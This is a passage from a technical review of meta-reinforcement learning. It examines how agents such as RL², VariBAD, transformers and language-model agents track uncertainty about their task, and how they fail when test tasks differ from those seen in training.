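The case for training the belief explicitly is strongest when rewards are rare or when an observation becomes useful only after the agent has learned how to respond to it. Zhang and Qian's robot-arm tasks and Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit fit this description, and agents with a trained belief did much better than RL² on both. But neither study included a recurrent hypernetwork. Testing one on these tasks would help show whether the agents need a separate training signal or only a better architecture.

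Agents have less need to track a belief on standard locomotion tasks. Choshen and Tamar point out that rewards there are frequent enough for a few exploratory actions to identify the task. When a cheetah has to run either forwards or backwards, for example, the agent can infer the direction from the first few rewards. Similar returns on such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles lasting uncertainty. On the two-armed bandit, uncertainty lasts through much of the trial, and both of Kuo and colleagues' agents still came close to the optimal return. Explicit training mainly improved the representation on that task.

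The data and training time required depend on the design. The method of Humplik and colleagues needs a label for every training task, which is easy to get in a simulator but may be impossible to get for recorded data. Kuo and colleagues report that prediction added 30% to 40% to training time. But VariBAD trained faster than RL² on one locomotion task, taking roughly 48 hours instead of 60, because its policy updates didn't have to pass through the recurrent network.

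Training an encoder to predict can also make it remember facts that don't affect the agent's choices. An encoder that has to predict images may store the colour of a wall, for example. By contrast, Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on reward discarded irrelevant variables. In all their locomotion tasks, including one where the robot's physical parameters varied, Zintgraf and colleagues trained their decoder to predict only rewards, because this worked better than also predicting the robot's movements.

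The split design can also help researchers learn what drives an agent's choices. In VariBAD and in the predictive agent of Kuo and colleagues, the policy has no memory of its own, so it gets information about earlier steps only through the belief vector. A researcher could edit that vector and observe the effect on the next action. But in some of Humplik and colleagues' agents, the policy has its own recurrent memory, so it could bypass the belief.

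## What happens when the task is unlike those in training?

An RL² agent learns to tell tasks apart only where doing so increased its reward in training, so any belief it forms can cover only the distinctions that were useful in training. An exact Bayesian agent has a similar limit, because if a task's prior probability is zero, no observation can raise it.

### Confident and wrong

Take an agent trained on two-armed bandits in which one arm pays with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75, in unknown order. Each loss on arm 1 multiplies the odds that arm 2 is the good one by 3. After two losses the odds are 9 to 1, so the agent should put a probability of 0.9 on arm 2 being good and expect it to pay

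0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

of the time. Now suppose that arm 1 really pays 0.3 of the time and arm 2 only 0.2. Two pulls of arm 1 both lose with probability 0.49. The agent then leaves the better arm for one that it expects to pay 70% of the time and that actually pays 20%.

More pulls don't correct the mistake. Let d be the number of wins on arm 1 and losses on arm 2, minus the number of losses on arm 1 and wins on arm 2. The agent's odds that arm 1 is the good one are 3ᵈ to 1. Its expected payouts for the two arms add up to 1 whatever d is, so it expects at least 0.5 from one of them and can never conclude that both are poor.

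The best policy for the training tasks is to pull arm 1 when d is positive, arm 2 when d is negative, and either when d is zero. On the real arms, each pull of arm 1 changes d by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and each pull of arm 2 changes it by 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so d tends to move back towards zero. These changes balance when the agent makes 60% of its pulls on arm 1 and 40% on arm 2, so it keeps switching between them for as long as the trial lasts. It wins 26% of its pulls, compared with the 30% it would win by always pulling arm 1. On about a quarter of its pulls, it is at least 90% sure that a particular arm pays with probability 0.75.

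Being unsure which known task it faces is different from recognising that none of them fits:

| Results | Probability that arm 2 is the good one | Chance of these results, training tasks | Chance of these results, real arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses on arm 1 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Five losses on each arm | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.055 |

After five losses on each arm, the agent's belief is the same as before the first pull, even though these results are about 240 times more likely on the real arms than on either training task. The last step of Bayes' rule removes that evidence by dividing by the overall probability of the results. An agent that stores only d can't recover it. A network with a larger memory might still hold the separate counts, but training didn't reward it for using them.

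### How much does a wrong prior cost?

A small prior probability on the right task, which researchers call a "grain of truth", can be enough. If 1% of the training trials had used two arms that both pay 0.25, ten losses would raise the exact posterior probability of that task to 71%. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that a grain of truth is enough in very long trials, where Bayesian methods eventually find the best policy anyway. This gives little assurance about short trials, which leave no time to recover.

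Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed priors give to any set of tasks. If expected payouts lie between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²ε less over a trial of H pulls than it would with the right one. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 20 out of a possible 100. The dependence on H² is provably unavoidable for the worst priors.

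A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to a wrong prior. Changing the prior changes the expected return of any fixed policy by at most Hε, so the policy that is optimal for the wrong prior falls at most 2Hε short of the best, or 0.2 in the same example. Neither bound helps with the task whose arms yield 0.3 and 0.2. The prior gave that task zero probability, so ε is 1 and both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

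Training on reward may also fail to teach the agent to recognise a task that does occur in training. When both arms yield 0.25, the agent's choice between them makes no difference, so recognising this task does not increase its reward. It would do so only if the trial offered a third option, such as a safe arm that yields 0.4.

### Transfer between bandits

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five kinds of two-armed bandit and tested them on all five. In one kind, the arms' payout rates were independent. In the other four, the rates summed to one. They were 0.1 and 0.9 in "easy", 0.25 and 0.75 in "medium", 0.4 and 0.6 in "hard", and any such pair in "uniform".

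Training on correlated arms hurt performance on independent ones. For example, if the arms win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the rule based on d counts wins on the 0.6 arm as evidence against the other, so the agent may never try the better arm. Agents trained on independent arms also did worse on correlated arms than agents trained on correlated ones, because they hadn't learned that a result on one arm gives information about the other.

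Agents trained on easy or medium pairs did well on uniform pairs. On hard pairs, they matched or slightly outperformed agents trained on hard pairs. Agents trained on hard pairs transferred relatively poorly to the other correlated bandits.

A difference in priors can't explain that last result. The best policy is the same for all four correlated distributions, since the sign of d always identifies the arm more likely to pay. Only the right degree of confidence differs. After two losses on arm 1, an agent trained on medium pairs should be 90% sure that arm 2 is better, while the correct figure for hard pairs is 69%. This overconfidence does no harm because the choice of arm is the same. An agent that had fully learned the hard pairs would therefore transfer perfectly, so the trained agents probably had not. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be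 the cause. The better arm in a hard pair has only a 0.2 higher probability of paying, which gives the outer loop a weak signal.

Confidence matters more when the agent must decide whether it is sure enough to act. The Tiger problem requires this decision, and Kuo and colleagues changed the accuracy of its hints between training and testing.

### Memorising tasks or inferring them

Designers often draw a fixed set of training tasks and reuse it, so that set becomes the prior. With 100 training mazes, a Bayes-optimal agent works out which of the 100 it is in, and any new maze has a prior probability of zero. Optimising fully on a small set therefore favours memorisation, even when the designer wanted a general strategy.

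*OmniRL* (2025) measured this with random MDPs of 16 states and 5 actions. The agent was trained to imitate an expert that knows the task, rather than with RL². The four training sets each had 128,000 sequences, drawn from different numbers of tasks. The table shows how far the error in predicting the expert's actions fell over a trial, and how many steps it took to fall by 80%.

| Training tasks | Largest fall, training tasks | Largest fall, new tasks | Steps to 80%, training tasks | Steps to 80%, new tasks |
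|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81% | 18% | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65% | 38% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 87% | 84% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 85% | at least 85% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When trained on 100 tasks, the model adapted quickly to those tasks but hardly at all to new ones. When trained on 128,000, it adapted similarly to both, but needed about six times as many steps on its training tasks as the model trained on 100. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable, because identifying one of 128,000 equally likely tasks takes 17 bits of evidence, compared with 6.6 bits for one of 100. A short test on familiar tasks can therefore make the model that memorised 100 tasks look like the better learner.

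Training for longer made the problem worse. With 100 tasks, performance on new tasks peaked after 2,000 iterations and then declined, while performance on the training tasks kept improving. With 10,000 tasks, the peak came at 72,000 iterations. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simpler supervised model. As training continued, the error on new tasks rose when there were 10 training tasks but fell steadily when there were 100. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models shift from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows, in several kinds of prediction problem.

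RL² agents also need many training tasks to generalize. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained them on between 10 and 100,000 procedurally generated levels of two video games. The agents needed about 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Agents trained on enough levels explored in the first episode and went straight to the target in the second.

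Generalization to harder levels also depended on the game. Agents trained on easy levels could handle harder ones in a game about collecting keys and opening doors, but not in a platform game. Alver and Precup attribute the difference to the risk of dying while exploring, since an agent that dies early carries nothing useful into the second episode.

Training on many tasks doesn't help much if the tasks are too similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates number from variety by training 480 supervised models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, spread over angles from 15° to 180°. Some models trained on many closely related tasks did well on new tasks from the same range but badly on tasks outside it. Even with 2,048 tasks, models did well on distant tasks only when the training range reached about 120°. Similarly, a million trials of the 0.25 and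 0.75 bandit still include only two tasks.

### Coping with larger shifts

RL² can fail completely when the new task is very different from those in training. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) reports that an agent trained on a simulated lunar lander and a running cheetah earned almost no reward on a one-legged hopper. In another case, an RL² agent learned to make a simulated ant walk forwards but couldn't make it walk backwards. Alver and Precup (2021) say the agent failed to compute the right belief because walking backwards was never a training task. But the agent may also have lacked the movements it needed, in which case a correct belief would not have helped.

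RL² is not always the worst choice when the task differs from those in training. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a test in which a simulated cheetah had to run at speeds outside the training range. RL² had a return of about −150 almost from the start, while MAML, a gradient-based method, never did better than −400.

One remedy is to give the network information that doesn't depend on the task distribution. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside each trial and fed its estimates of each action's value to an RL² agent, along with a count of how often the agent had tried each action. With enough data, these estimates approach the true values on any MDP, including those outside the training distribution. The RL³ agent did better than RL² on all five altered versions of a grid world. When moves became more predictable, both agents' scores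 improved, but RL³'s gain was 80% larger. On altered bandits, RL³ scored 434.9 and RL² scored 430.2, each with a standard error of 2.8, so that difference could be due to chance.

Such estimates would show that the 0.3 and 0.2 arms are both poor. But an agent trained only on the 0.25 and 0.75 pairs could ignore these extra inputs, since d already contains all the information it needs in training. They help only if the training tasks vary enough that d alone is not sufficient.

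Recent methods are also meant to broaden the agent's training experience. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) adds artificial tasks to the training set. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaSTAR, which trains on recorded data and on trajectories generated by a learned model. On tasks outside the training distribution, MetaSTAR reached high performance within the first episode, while the performance of rival methods such as CORRO fell significantly. These methods are designed to help an agent act well on unfamiliar tasks, which it can do without recognising that they are unfamiliar.

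### Trials longer than those in training

A network can also learn a strategy that suits only the trial length it trained on. In the earlier problem with one known and one unknown arm, suppose the known arm gives a reward with probability 0.6. The agent should try the unknown arm first if four pulls remain, but not if only three do. An agent trained on three-pull trials therefore learns to stay with the known arm. If it does the same in a 100-pull trial, it never learns about the unknown arm, and no result gives it a reason to switch.

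Longer trials can also push the network's activations, or an input such as the number of the current pull, outside their training range. In the VariBAD paper's experiments, RL²'s performance dropped when a trial ran past the four episodes used in training.

Other agents cope better with tasks that last longer than those in training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, trained with one to six episodes per trial, could still adapt when given more. The agent receives the number of episodes as an input, so it can learn to adjust its exploration to the time available. In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained for 50 steps with each partner performed stably for 500. This shows that its memory didn't break down, but if it had identified its partner early, it had little left to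 learn.

Training on long trials doesn't always solve the problem. In Bhatia and colleagues' random MDPs, RL² got worse as the trial grew beyond 500 steps, even on tasks from the training distribution, while the version with value estimates kept improving.

### When rewards are too rare to learn from

An agent can also fail on tasks it trained on, if it found too little reward during training for the outer loop to learn from. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of exploration. A trained agent explores a new task to identify it. During training, the agent must also try different ways of exploring to discover which works best. In one of the paper's problems, a treasure is hidden in tall grass, and the agent can either search the grass or climb a mountain to see where the treasure is. Climbing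 is better, but the agent can learn this only if, during training, it happens to climb the mountain and then use what it saw.

Alver and Precup (2021) give a different explanation for RL²'s trouble with rare rewards, which is that the agent can't update its belief without a reward. This is only partly right. If a treasure could be in any of ten places, finding nothing in one of them rules that place out. An agent could learn to use that evidence if the outer loop rewards it often enough for doing so.

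Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues added two bonuses to VariBAD during training. One rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, so a familiar place counts as new if the agent arrives with a different belief. The other rewards visits to places where the decoder predicts badly, because the belief is unreliable early in training. Both bonuses shrink as training proceeds, so the final agent doesn't keep exploring for its own sake. The method learned good strategies in problems where existing methods failed. *MELD* (2020) uses a simpler approach, with frequent, informative rewards in training, when researchers can measure them in a laboratory, and rare ones in testing.

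Training can also discourage exploration when rewards are plentiful. In the earlier three-pull problem with a known arm that gives 0.55, trying the unknown arm lowers expected reward by 0.05 at first and raises it by 0.125 later. The agent gets the later gain only if it responds correctly to the result. Early in training it doesn't, so exploring only lowers its return. The outer loop then makes exploration less likely, which leaves fewer chances to learn the right response. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) shows that this can keep returns low however long training continues. It proposes training one policy to gather information and another to use it, so that the exploring policy isn't penalized for its low rewards.

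### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *ambiguity*, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores this difference. Suppose it can take a sure reward of 0 or draw from a box of marbles with unknown values. If its prior makes −1, 0 and +1 equally likely, it is indifferent between the two options, just as it would be if the box were known to contain those values in equal numbers. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the training procedure to produce agents that respond to risk and ambiguity.

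For risk, they made the environment's random outcomes depend on the agent's own value estimates. If action a normally leads to outcome o with probability T(o | a), and the agent values that outcome at V(o), training uses

ρ(o | a) ∝ T(o | a) · exp(βV(o)).

A negative β makes good outcomes rarer in training. For example, if a draw gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, setting β = −1 lowers the chance of +1 in training from 50% to 12%, and the average reward from 0 to −0.76. The agent therefore learns to prefer a guaranteed reward of 0 over the draw. For small β, the learned value of an action is approximately its ordinary expected value plus β times the variance of its reward, so a negative β penalises variable rewards and a positive β favours them.

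The agents chose between an urn whose ten marbles were all the same colour and an urn with mixed contents. In tests, the first urn always paid 0. With β = −1, agents that could see the contents usually chose the first urn, and they took more risks as β increased. Changing β makes an agent more cautious or more daring about possibilities it already knows, but doesn't help it notice an unfamiliar one.

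In their experiment on ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 agents separately on urns with red, white and green marbles. Training made the agents agree about familiar urns, but not about colours they had never seen. Another agent, the *top-policy*, received only the mean and spread of their value estimates. It trained on urns that also contained blue marbles, which were new to the other 20.

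The test used yellow marbles, which no agent had seen before. The more yellow marbles an urn contained, the more the 20 agents disagreed about its value. The top-policy's response to yellow marbles depended on the value of blue marbles, which had also once been unfamiliar. It tended to avoid urns with many yellow marbles if blue had been worth −1, and to choose them if blue had been worth +1 or +2.

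The method also worked in a grid world where grey was the new marble colour. Agents with bad experience of unfamiliar marbles picked up fewer grey ones. They also picked up slightly fewer green ones, which they knew to be good, because they had to steer around more obstacles.

### Noticing that no known task fits

A yellow marble is unfamiliar at first sight, but arms that win with probability 0.3 and 0.2 produce only wins and losses, which the agent has seen many times. Two losses in two pulls of arm 1 are little evidence that the task is new, because the training tasks produce that result 31% of the time. Agents trained on the 0.25 and 0.75 pairs should all respond in the same way, so their agreement would not show that the task is familiar.

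Evidence that the task is unlike those in training builds up over many pulls. On the training tasks, a Bayes-optimal agent always has at least a 0.5 chance of winning its next pull, so it would win five or fewer of its first 20 pulls in at most about 2% of trials. On the arms with win probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it would win about five on average. A separate monitor could compare the agent's expected and actual rewards, and raise an alarm when the actual total falls too far short. This would detect the unfamiliar task in roughly half of such trials by the twentieth pull, with few false alarms.

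The monitor would not detect a shift that changed the right action without lowering the reward. If the arms gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.95, an agent that settled on the 0.75 arm would get exactly the reward it expected, and nothing would indicate that the other arm was better.

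## Do transformer and language-model agents track task uncertainty?

Most of the agents in earlier sections were recurrent, so they had to fit all their information about a task into a vector of fixed size. A *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps a record of the trial and uses it again at every step. It can therefore act on a belief about the task without carrying that belief from step to step.

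### Looking back instead of carrying forward

A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for every step i so far, and a query q for the current step. An operation called *attention* then outputs

∑ᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ ∝ exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of the keys and the weights αᵢ add up to one. Steps whose keys match the query get the most weight.

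Suppose the task is a single arm whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The record starts with two dummy entries, with values 1 and 0, and then lists each pull with its reward as the value. If attention weights every entry equally, its output after w wins in n pulls is (w + 1)/(n + 2), which is the arm's expected payout. The amount of evidence behind this average can't be read from the average alone. A second attention operation, also with equal weights, could supply it by giving both dummy entries the value 1 and every pull the value 0, so that its output is 2/(n + 2). Together, the two outputs determine the whole belief about the payout rate. The network can recompute them from the record at each step, without storing a running count.

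To show that a transformer has a belief about its task, we need evidence that the network has computed something like the posterior by the time it acts. Finding the information needed for the posterior in its memory is not evidence of one, because the memory holds the full record, which is always a sufficient statistic.

Transformers can also store partial results, because later steps can attend to activations from earlier ones. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) trained a transformer to do in-context reinforcement learning on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The model cached intermediate computations at earlier positions and looked them up when it had to choose. Its strategy did not fit the standard description of model-free or model-based planning.

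An experiment with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent suggests that condensing the past is harder for a transformer than looking it up. The agent could attend directly to a limited number of past activations, and older information could reach it only through those activations. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that performance over five episodes, or at most 1,500 steps, kept improving as the number of stored activations rose from 300 to 700, even though 300 were in principle enough to pass on information from the whole trial. The researchers concluded that the agent could use activations it looked up more easily than information implicit in them.

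### What each kind of training should produce

Researchers have trained transformers to adapt within a trial in three main ways. With perfect training, each leads to a different policy.

| What the transformer learns from | Ideal result |
|---|---|
| Reward over whole trials | The Bayes-optimal policy |
| Records of a learning algorithm at work | A copy of that algorithm |
| The best action for the true task | Thompson sampling |

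The Adaptive Agent takes the first route and is essentially RL² with a transformer as its memory. It acts in a simulated 3D world with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, where rules that may be hidden determine what happens when objects meet. For example, the agent might have to find out which two objects combine into the one it needs. During training, a curriculum favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, so the agent's effective prior is the mix of tasks the curriculum selects.

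On 1,000 held-out tasks, giving the agent more episodes improved its final score in over 80% of cases. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did. It tried different combinations of objects first, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. An agent uncertain about the rules should do this, but an agent could also do it by remembering what it had tried, since each combination either works or doesn't. The researchers also trained the agent to predict rewards up to four steps ahead, so return was not the only training signal for its memory.

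*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) made this kind of training practical with long records and stored experience. The agent learns with many discount factors at once and usually acts with one of at least 0.999. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight, compared with less than 1% at the 0.99 that Duan and colleagues used.

On nine tasks that depend heavily on recall, AMAGO averaged 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best recurrent baseline averaged 0.19. In a T-shaped maze, AMAGO could use a signal from the first step to choose correctly at step 10,000. The baseline used a different learning algorithm, so the architecture doesn't account for the whole gap. These tasks are also weak evidence about uncertainty, because the agent only has to retrieve something it has already seen. On a robotics benchmark, success on new tasks fell slightly as the record grew, and Grigsby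 and colleagues suspect overfitting.

The second route is *algorithm distillation*. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, with the loss

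−∑ₜ log P(aₜ | history up to t).

The algorithm improves during each record, so the transformer has to learn to improve too in order to copy it. If the algorithm is UCB, a perfect copy explores as UCB does and is Bayes-optimal only if UCB is.

One of their tests used bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The rewards favoured the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. RL² and the transformer distilled from UCB both learned within the trial on bandits like those in training, but the distilled transformer did better on the reversed bandits, perhaps because it is less Bayesian. If a single arm is best, the training tasks give each odd arm a prior probability of 0.19 of being that arm and each even arm 0.01. A Bayes-optimal agent should use that prior and will do worse when it is wrong, whereas UCB does not use it. Giving RL² a transformer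 instead of an LSTM generally did not help.

A distilled agent also inherits the learning speed of the algorithm it was distilled from. Grigsby and colleagues compared distillation with AMAGO in a dark room where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. AMAGO adapted within the first 500 steps, while the distilled agent took several thousand steps longer to reach its best performance.

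The *decision-pretrained transformer*, introduced in 2023, takes the third route. It learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of interactions with that task. The designer supplies the best action during training. This is the imitation problem that Ortega and colleagues analysed, so sampling actions from an ideal model's predictions is Thompson sampling.

When an episode has several steps, it also matters how often the agent resamples its guess about the task. Suppose a goal lies five steps to the left or five to the right, with equal probability. A Thompson sampler that picks one side and keeps to it reaches an end in five steps. An agent that samples again at every step wanders at random and needs 25 steps on average, even though its choice probabilities match its belief at every step.

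OmniRL, described in the last section, also learns from experts that know the task. This kind of training can make a transformer sensitive to evidence about its task, but gives it no incentive to seek that evidence.

Later work has combined these ideas with separate belief modules. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) trained a transformer to infer the task from states and rewards alone. This can work for robots because their movements show up in the state. It would fail on an ordinary bandit, where a reward gives little information about the task without a record of which arm the agent pulled.

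### Beliefs in transformers trained to predict

The most detailed evidence about beliefs inside transformers comes from models that predict the next token and take no actions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A hidden task is the special case where the hidden state never changes.

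After token x, an ideal predictor changes its belief b to

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where b is a row of probabilities, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. This is Bayes' rule, with an extra step for the movement of the hidden state.

In the first experiment there were three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs formed a fractal pattern. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the network's *residual stream*, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The probe recovered the fractal from 64 activations. The match improved during training, persisted on the 80% of inputs not used for fitting, and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

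*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of a transformer trained on poker games, gives a mathematical reason to expect a linear code. The probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so a network that stores the belief directly can predict the event in a single step. This makes a linear code convenient but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

In the three-state experiment, the correct next-token prediction also identified the belief, so any good predictor had to contain that information near its output. Separating beliefs from immediate predictions requires a hidden process in which different beliefs imply the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats three moves: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random digit. Before the first token, the three positions in the cycle are equally likely. After 1 and then 0, two positions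 are possible, and after 0 and then 1, only one is. In all three situations the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the predictions for later digits differ.

They tested this on a more complicated process with 36 possible beliefs. Distances between beliefs in the network's activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The match appeared only when the probe used activations from all the layers together. Some distinctions that mattered for later tokens had disappeared by the final layer, where only the next token matters. A probe of only an agent's last layer could likewise miss a belief that the agent had used earlier in its computation.

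### Compactness and natural text

The same approach can test whether a network represents its belief compactly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent hidden processes, each with three states (*Transformers learn factored representations*). A joint belief, which assigns a probability to each combination of hidden states, varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. A joint belief would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so limited width was not the reason.

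For bandits with independent arms, this suggests that a transformer could learn a separate belief for each arm. Separate beliefs lose information when the arms are related, as in the belief module of Humplik and colleagues. When Shai and colleagues linked their five processes so that separate beliefs were no longer enough, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added the missing dimensions later in training.

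Exact beliefs are much harder to compute for natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searched for belief-like structures in language models, notes that there are no correct labels to check them against. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable to the text. A language model wrote ordinary documents while one of eight nudges to its activations, arranged in a ring, slightly altered its choice of words. At each token, the nudge stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Because this procedure was known, Jerpelea could compute the exact posterior over the eight nudges at every token.

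A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict these documents. A linear probe of its activations explained 49% of the variance in the posterior, compared with 41% for a control network trained on text where a change could lead to any of the other seven nudges. So most of what the probe recovered did not depend on the rule for how the variable changed. The two networks were indistinguishable before the first change in each document, where the rule is useless, as expected if the extra 8 points came from using it.

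These probes show what a model's activations contain, but not whether altering them would change its behaviour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) altered the activations of a language model that had inferred the mean μ and spread σ of a distribution. The activations for different values of μ and σ lay on curved surfaces. Moving them in a straight line to change one quantity could also change the other, while edits that followed the surface had fewer side effects. Experiments on agents would face the same difficulty, because an edit meant to change only the agent's uncertainty could also change its estimate of the payout. However, σ is the spread of the data, not the model's uncertainty, since a model can be confident or unsure about σ itself.

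Comparable probes of transformers trained on reward seem to be rare. Training on reward puts less pressure on a network to distinguish histories than training on prediction does, so the Adaptive Agent and AMAGO may not have the same kind of belief geometry.

### Teaching a language model to use several attempts

Language models adapt to the text in their context, but ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach them to explore. If every attempt is scored separately, a failure that reveals something useful gets no more reward than any other failure. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the language models of the time did not explore reliably in bandit problems without a lot of help. Today's models are much stronger, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

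Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea behind RL² to an agent called LaMer. They used Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Each trial gives it up to three episodes at the same task, from the same starting point, and ends early if it succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The return credited to an action in episode n is

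G = gₙ + γ gₙ₊₁ + γ² gₙ₊₂ + …,

where gₙ is the discounted reward still to come in that episode, the later terms are the returns of whole episodes, and γ is usually 0.6. An action that fails but makes the next episode succeed therefore gets some of the credit, and so does the reflection.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method tested on these tasks. It shows the percentage of tasks each method solved within one, two or three attempts.

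| Task | Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, where the agent has to avoid hidden mines, and in Webshop, a simulated online shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of an agent that gives up some early reward for information. But LaMer also gained 11.8 points by the third attempt in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the whole board is visible and there is no hidden task to infer. Some of its advantage on the other tasks may likewise come from learning to correct mistakes rather than from tracking uncertainty.

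Agents don't always do best with their full history in context. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer that kept only the record of earlier episodes, only the reflections, or both. By the third attempt, the version with only reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks, compared with 74.4% for both and 69.5% for the record alone. The order was the same in Sokoban. The reflections partly served as a compressed memory, like a recurrent network's hidden state, even though the architecture didn't require one. But a reflection is advice about what to do next, and nobody compared its contents with a posterior.

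### Comparing written beliefs with the exact posterior

A language model can also describe in text which tasks it might be facing. Text is easier to inspect than activations, but the stated belief may differ from the one a probe would find, and neither necessarily determines the model's actions.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's stated beliefs with the evidence and with its actions. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups one at a time or give its answer. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The simulator can use the task's rules to rule out every answer that contradicts what the agent has seen. The line is exact if it matches the remaining answers, too narrow if it leaves one out, and too wide if it includes one already ruled out.

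They tested three open vision-language models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Before any extra training, the lines were exact on 47% to 48% of turns in HiddenGames, a set of small games and puzzles, and on 76% to 82% of turns in Pro-Worlds, where the agent explores a large picture through a small window. The models often did not act on them. When the evidence was insufficient and a model had just listed several possible answers, it still gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

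Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), trains the decision to answer or continue. A simulated teacher looks ahead from the exact posterior b and gives each possible action u a probability π*(u | b). The agent's reward for an action is

R = log π*(u | b).

If the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup earns about 0, while naming cup 4 earns −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. The reward never depends on the written line, but each update makes both the line and the action that followed it more likely, or both less likely.

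An ordinary reward for a correct final answer contains some of the same information. Its average over many episodes with the same evidence equals the posterior probability that the answer is right. But a single episode gives only a 1 or a 0, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a justified answer. The signal can also vanish. When Sin and colleagues trained on final answers with GRPO, which compares groups of episodes of the same task, 19% to 53% of the groups contained no success after 50 updates, so the model learned nothing from them. RLVB gives the agent feedback on every turn and penalises guessing more steeply than a loss of expected reward would.

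The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. They trained only on HiddenGames.

| Agent | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no written belief | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| Untrained, with written belief | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Trained on final answers (GRPO) | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Trained on final answers and a judge's scores for its beliefs | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
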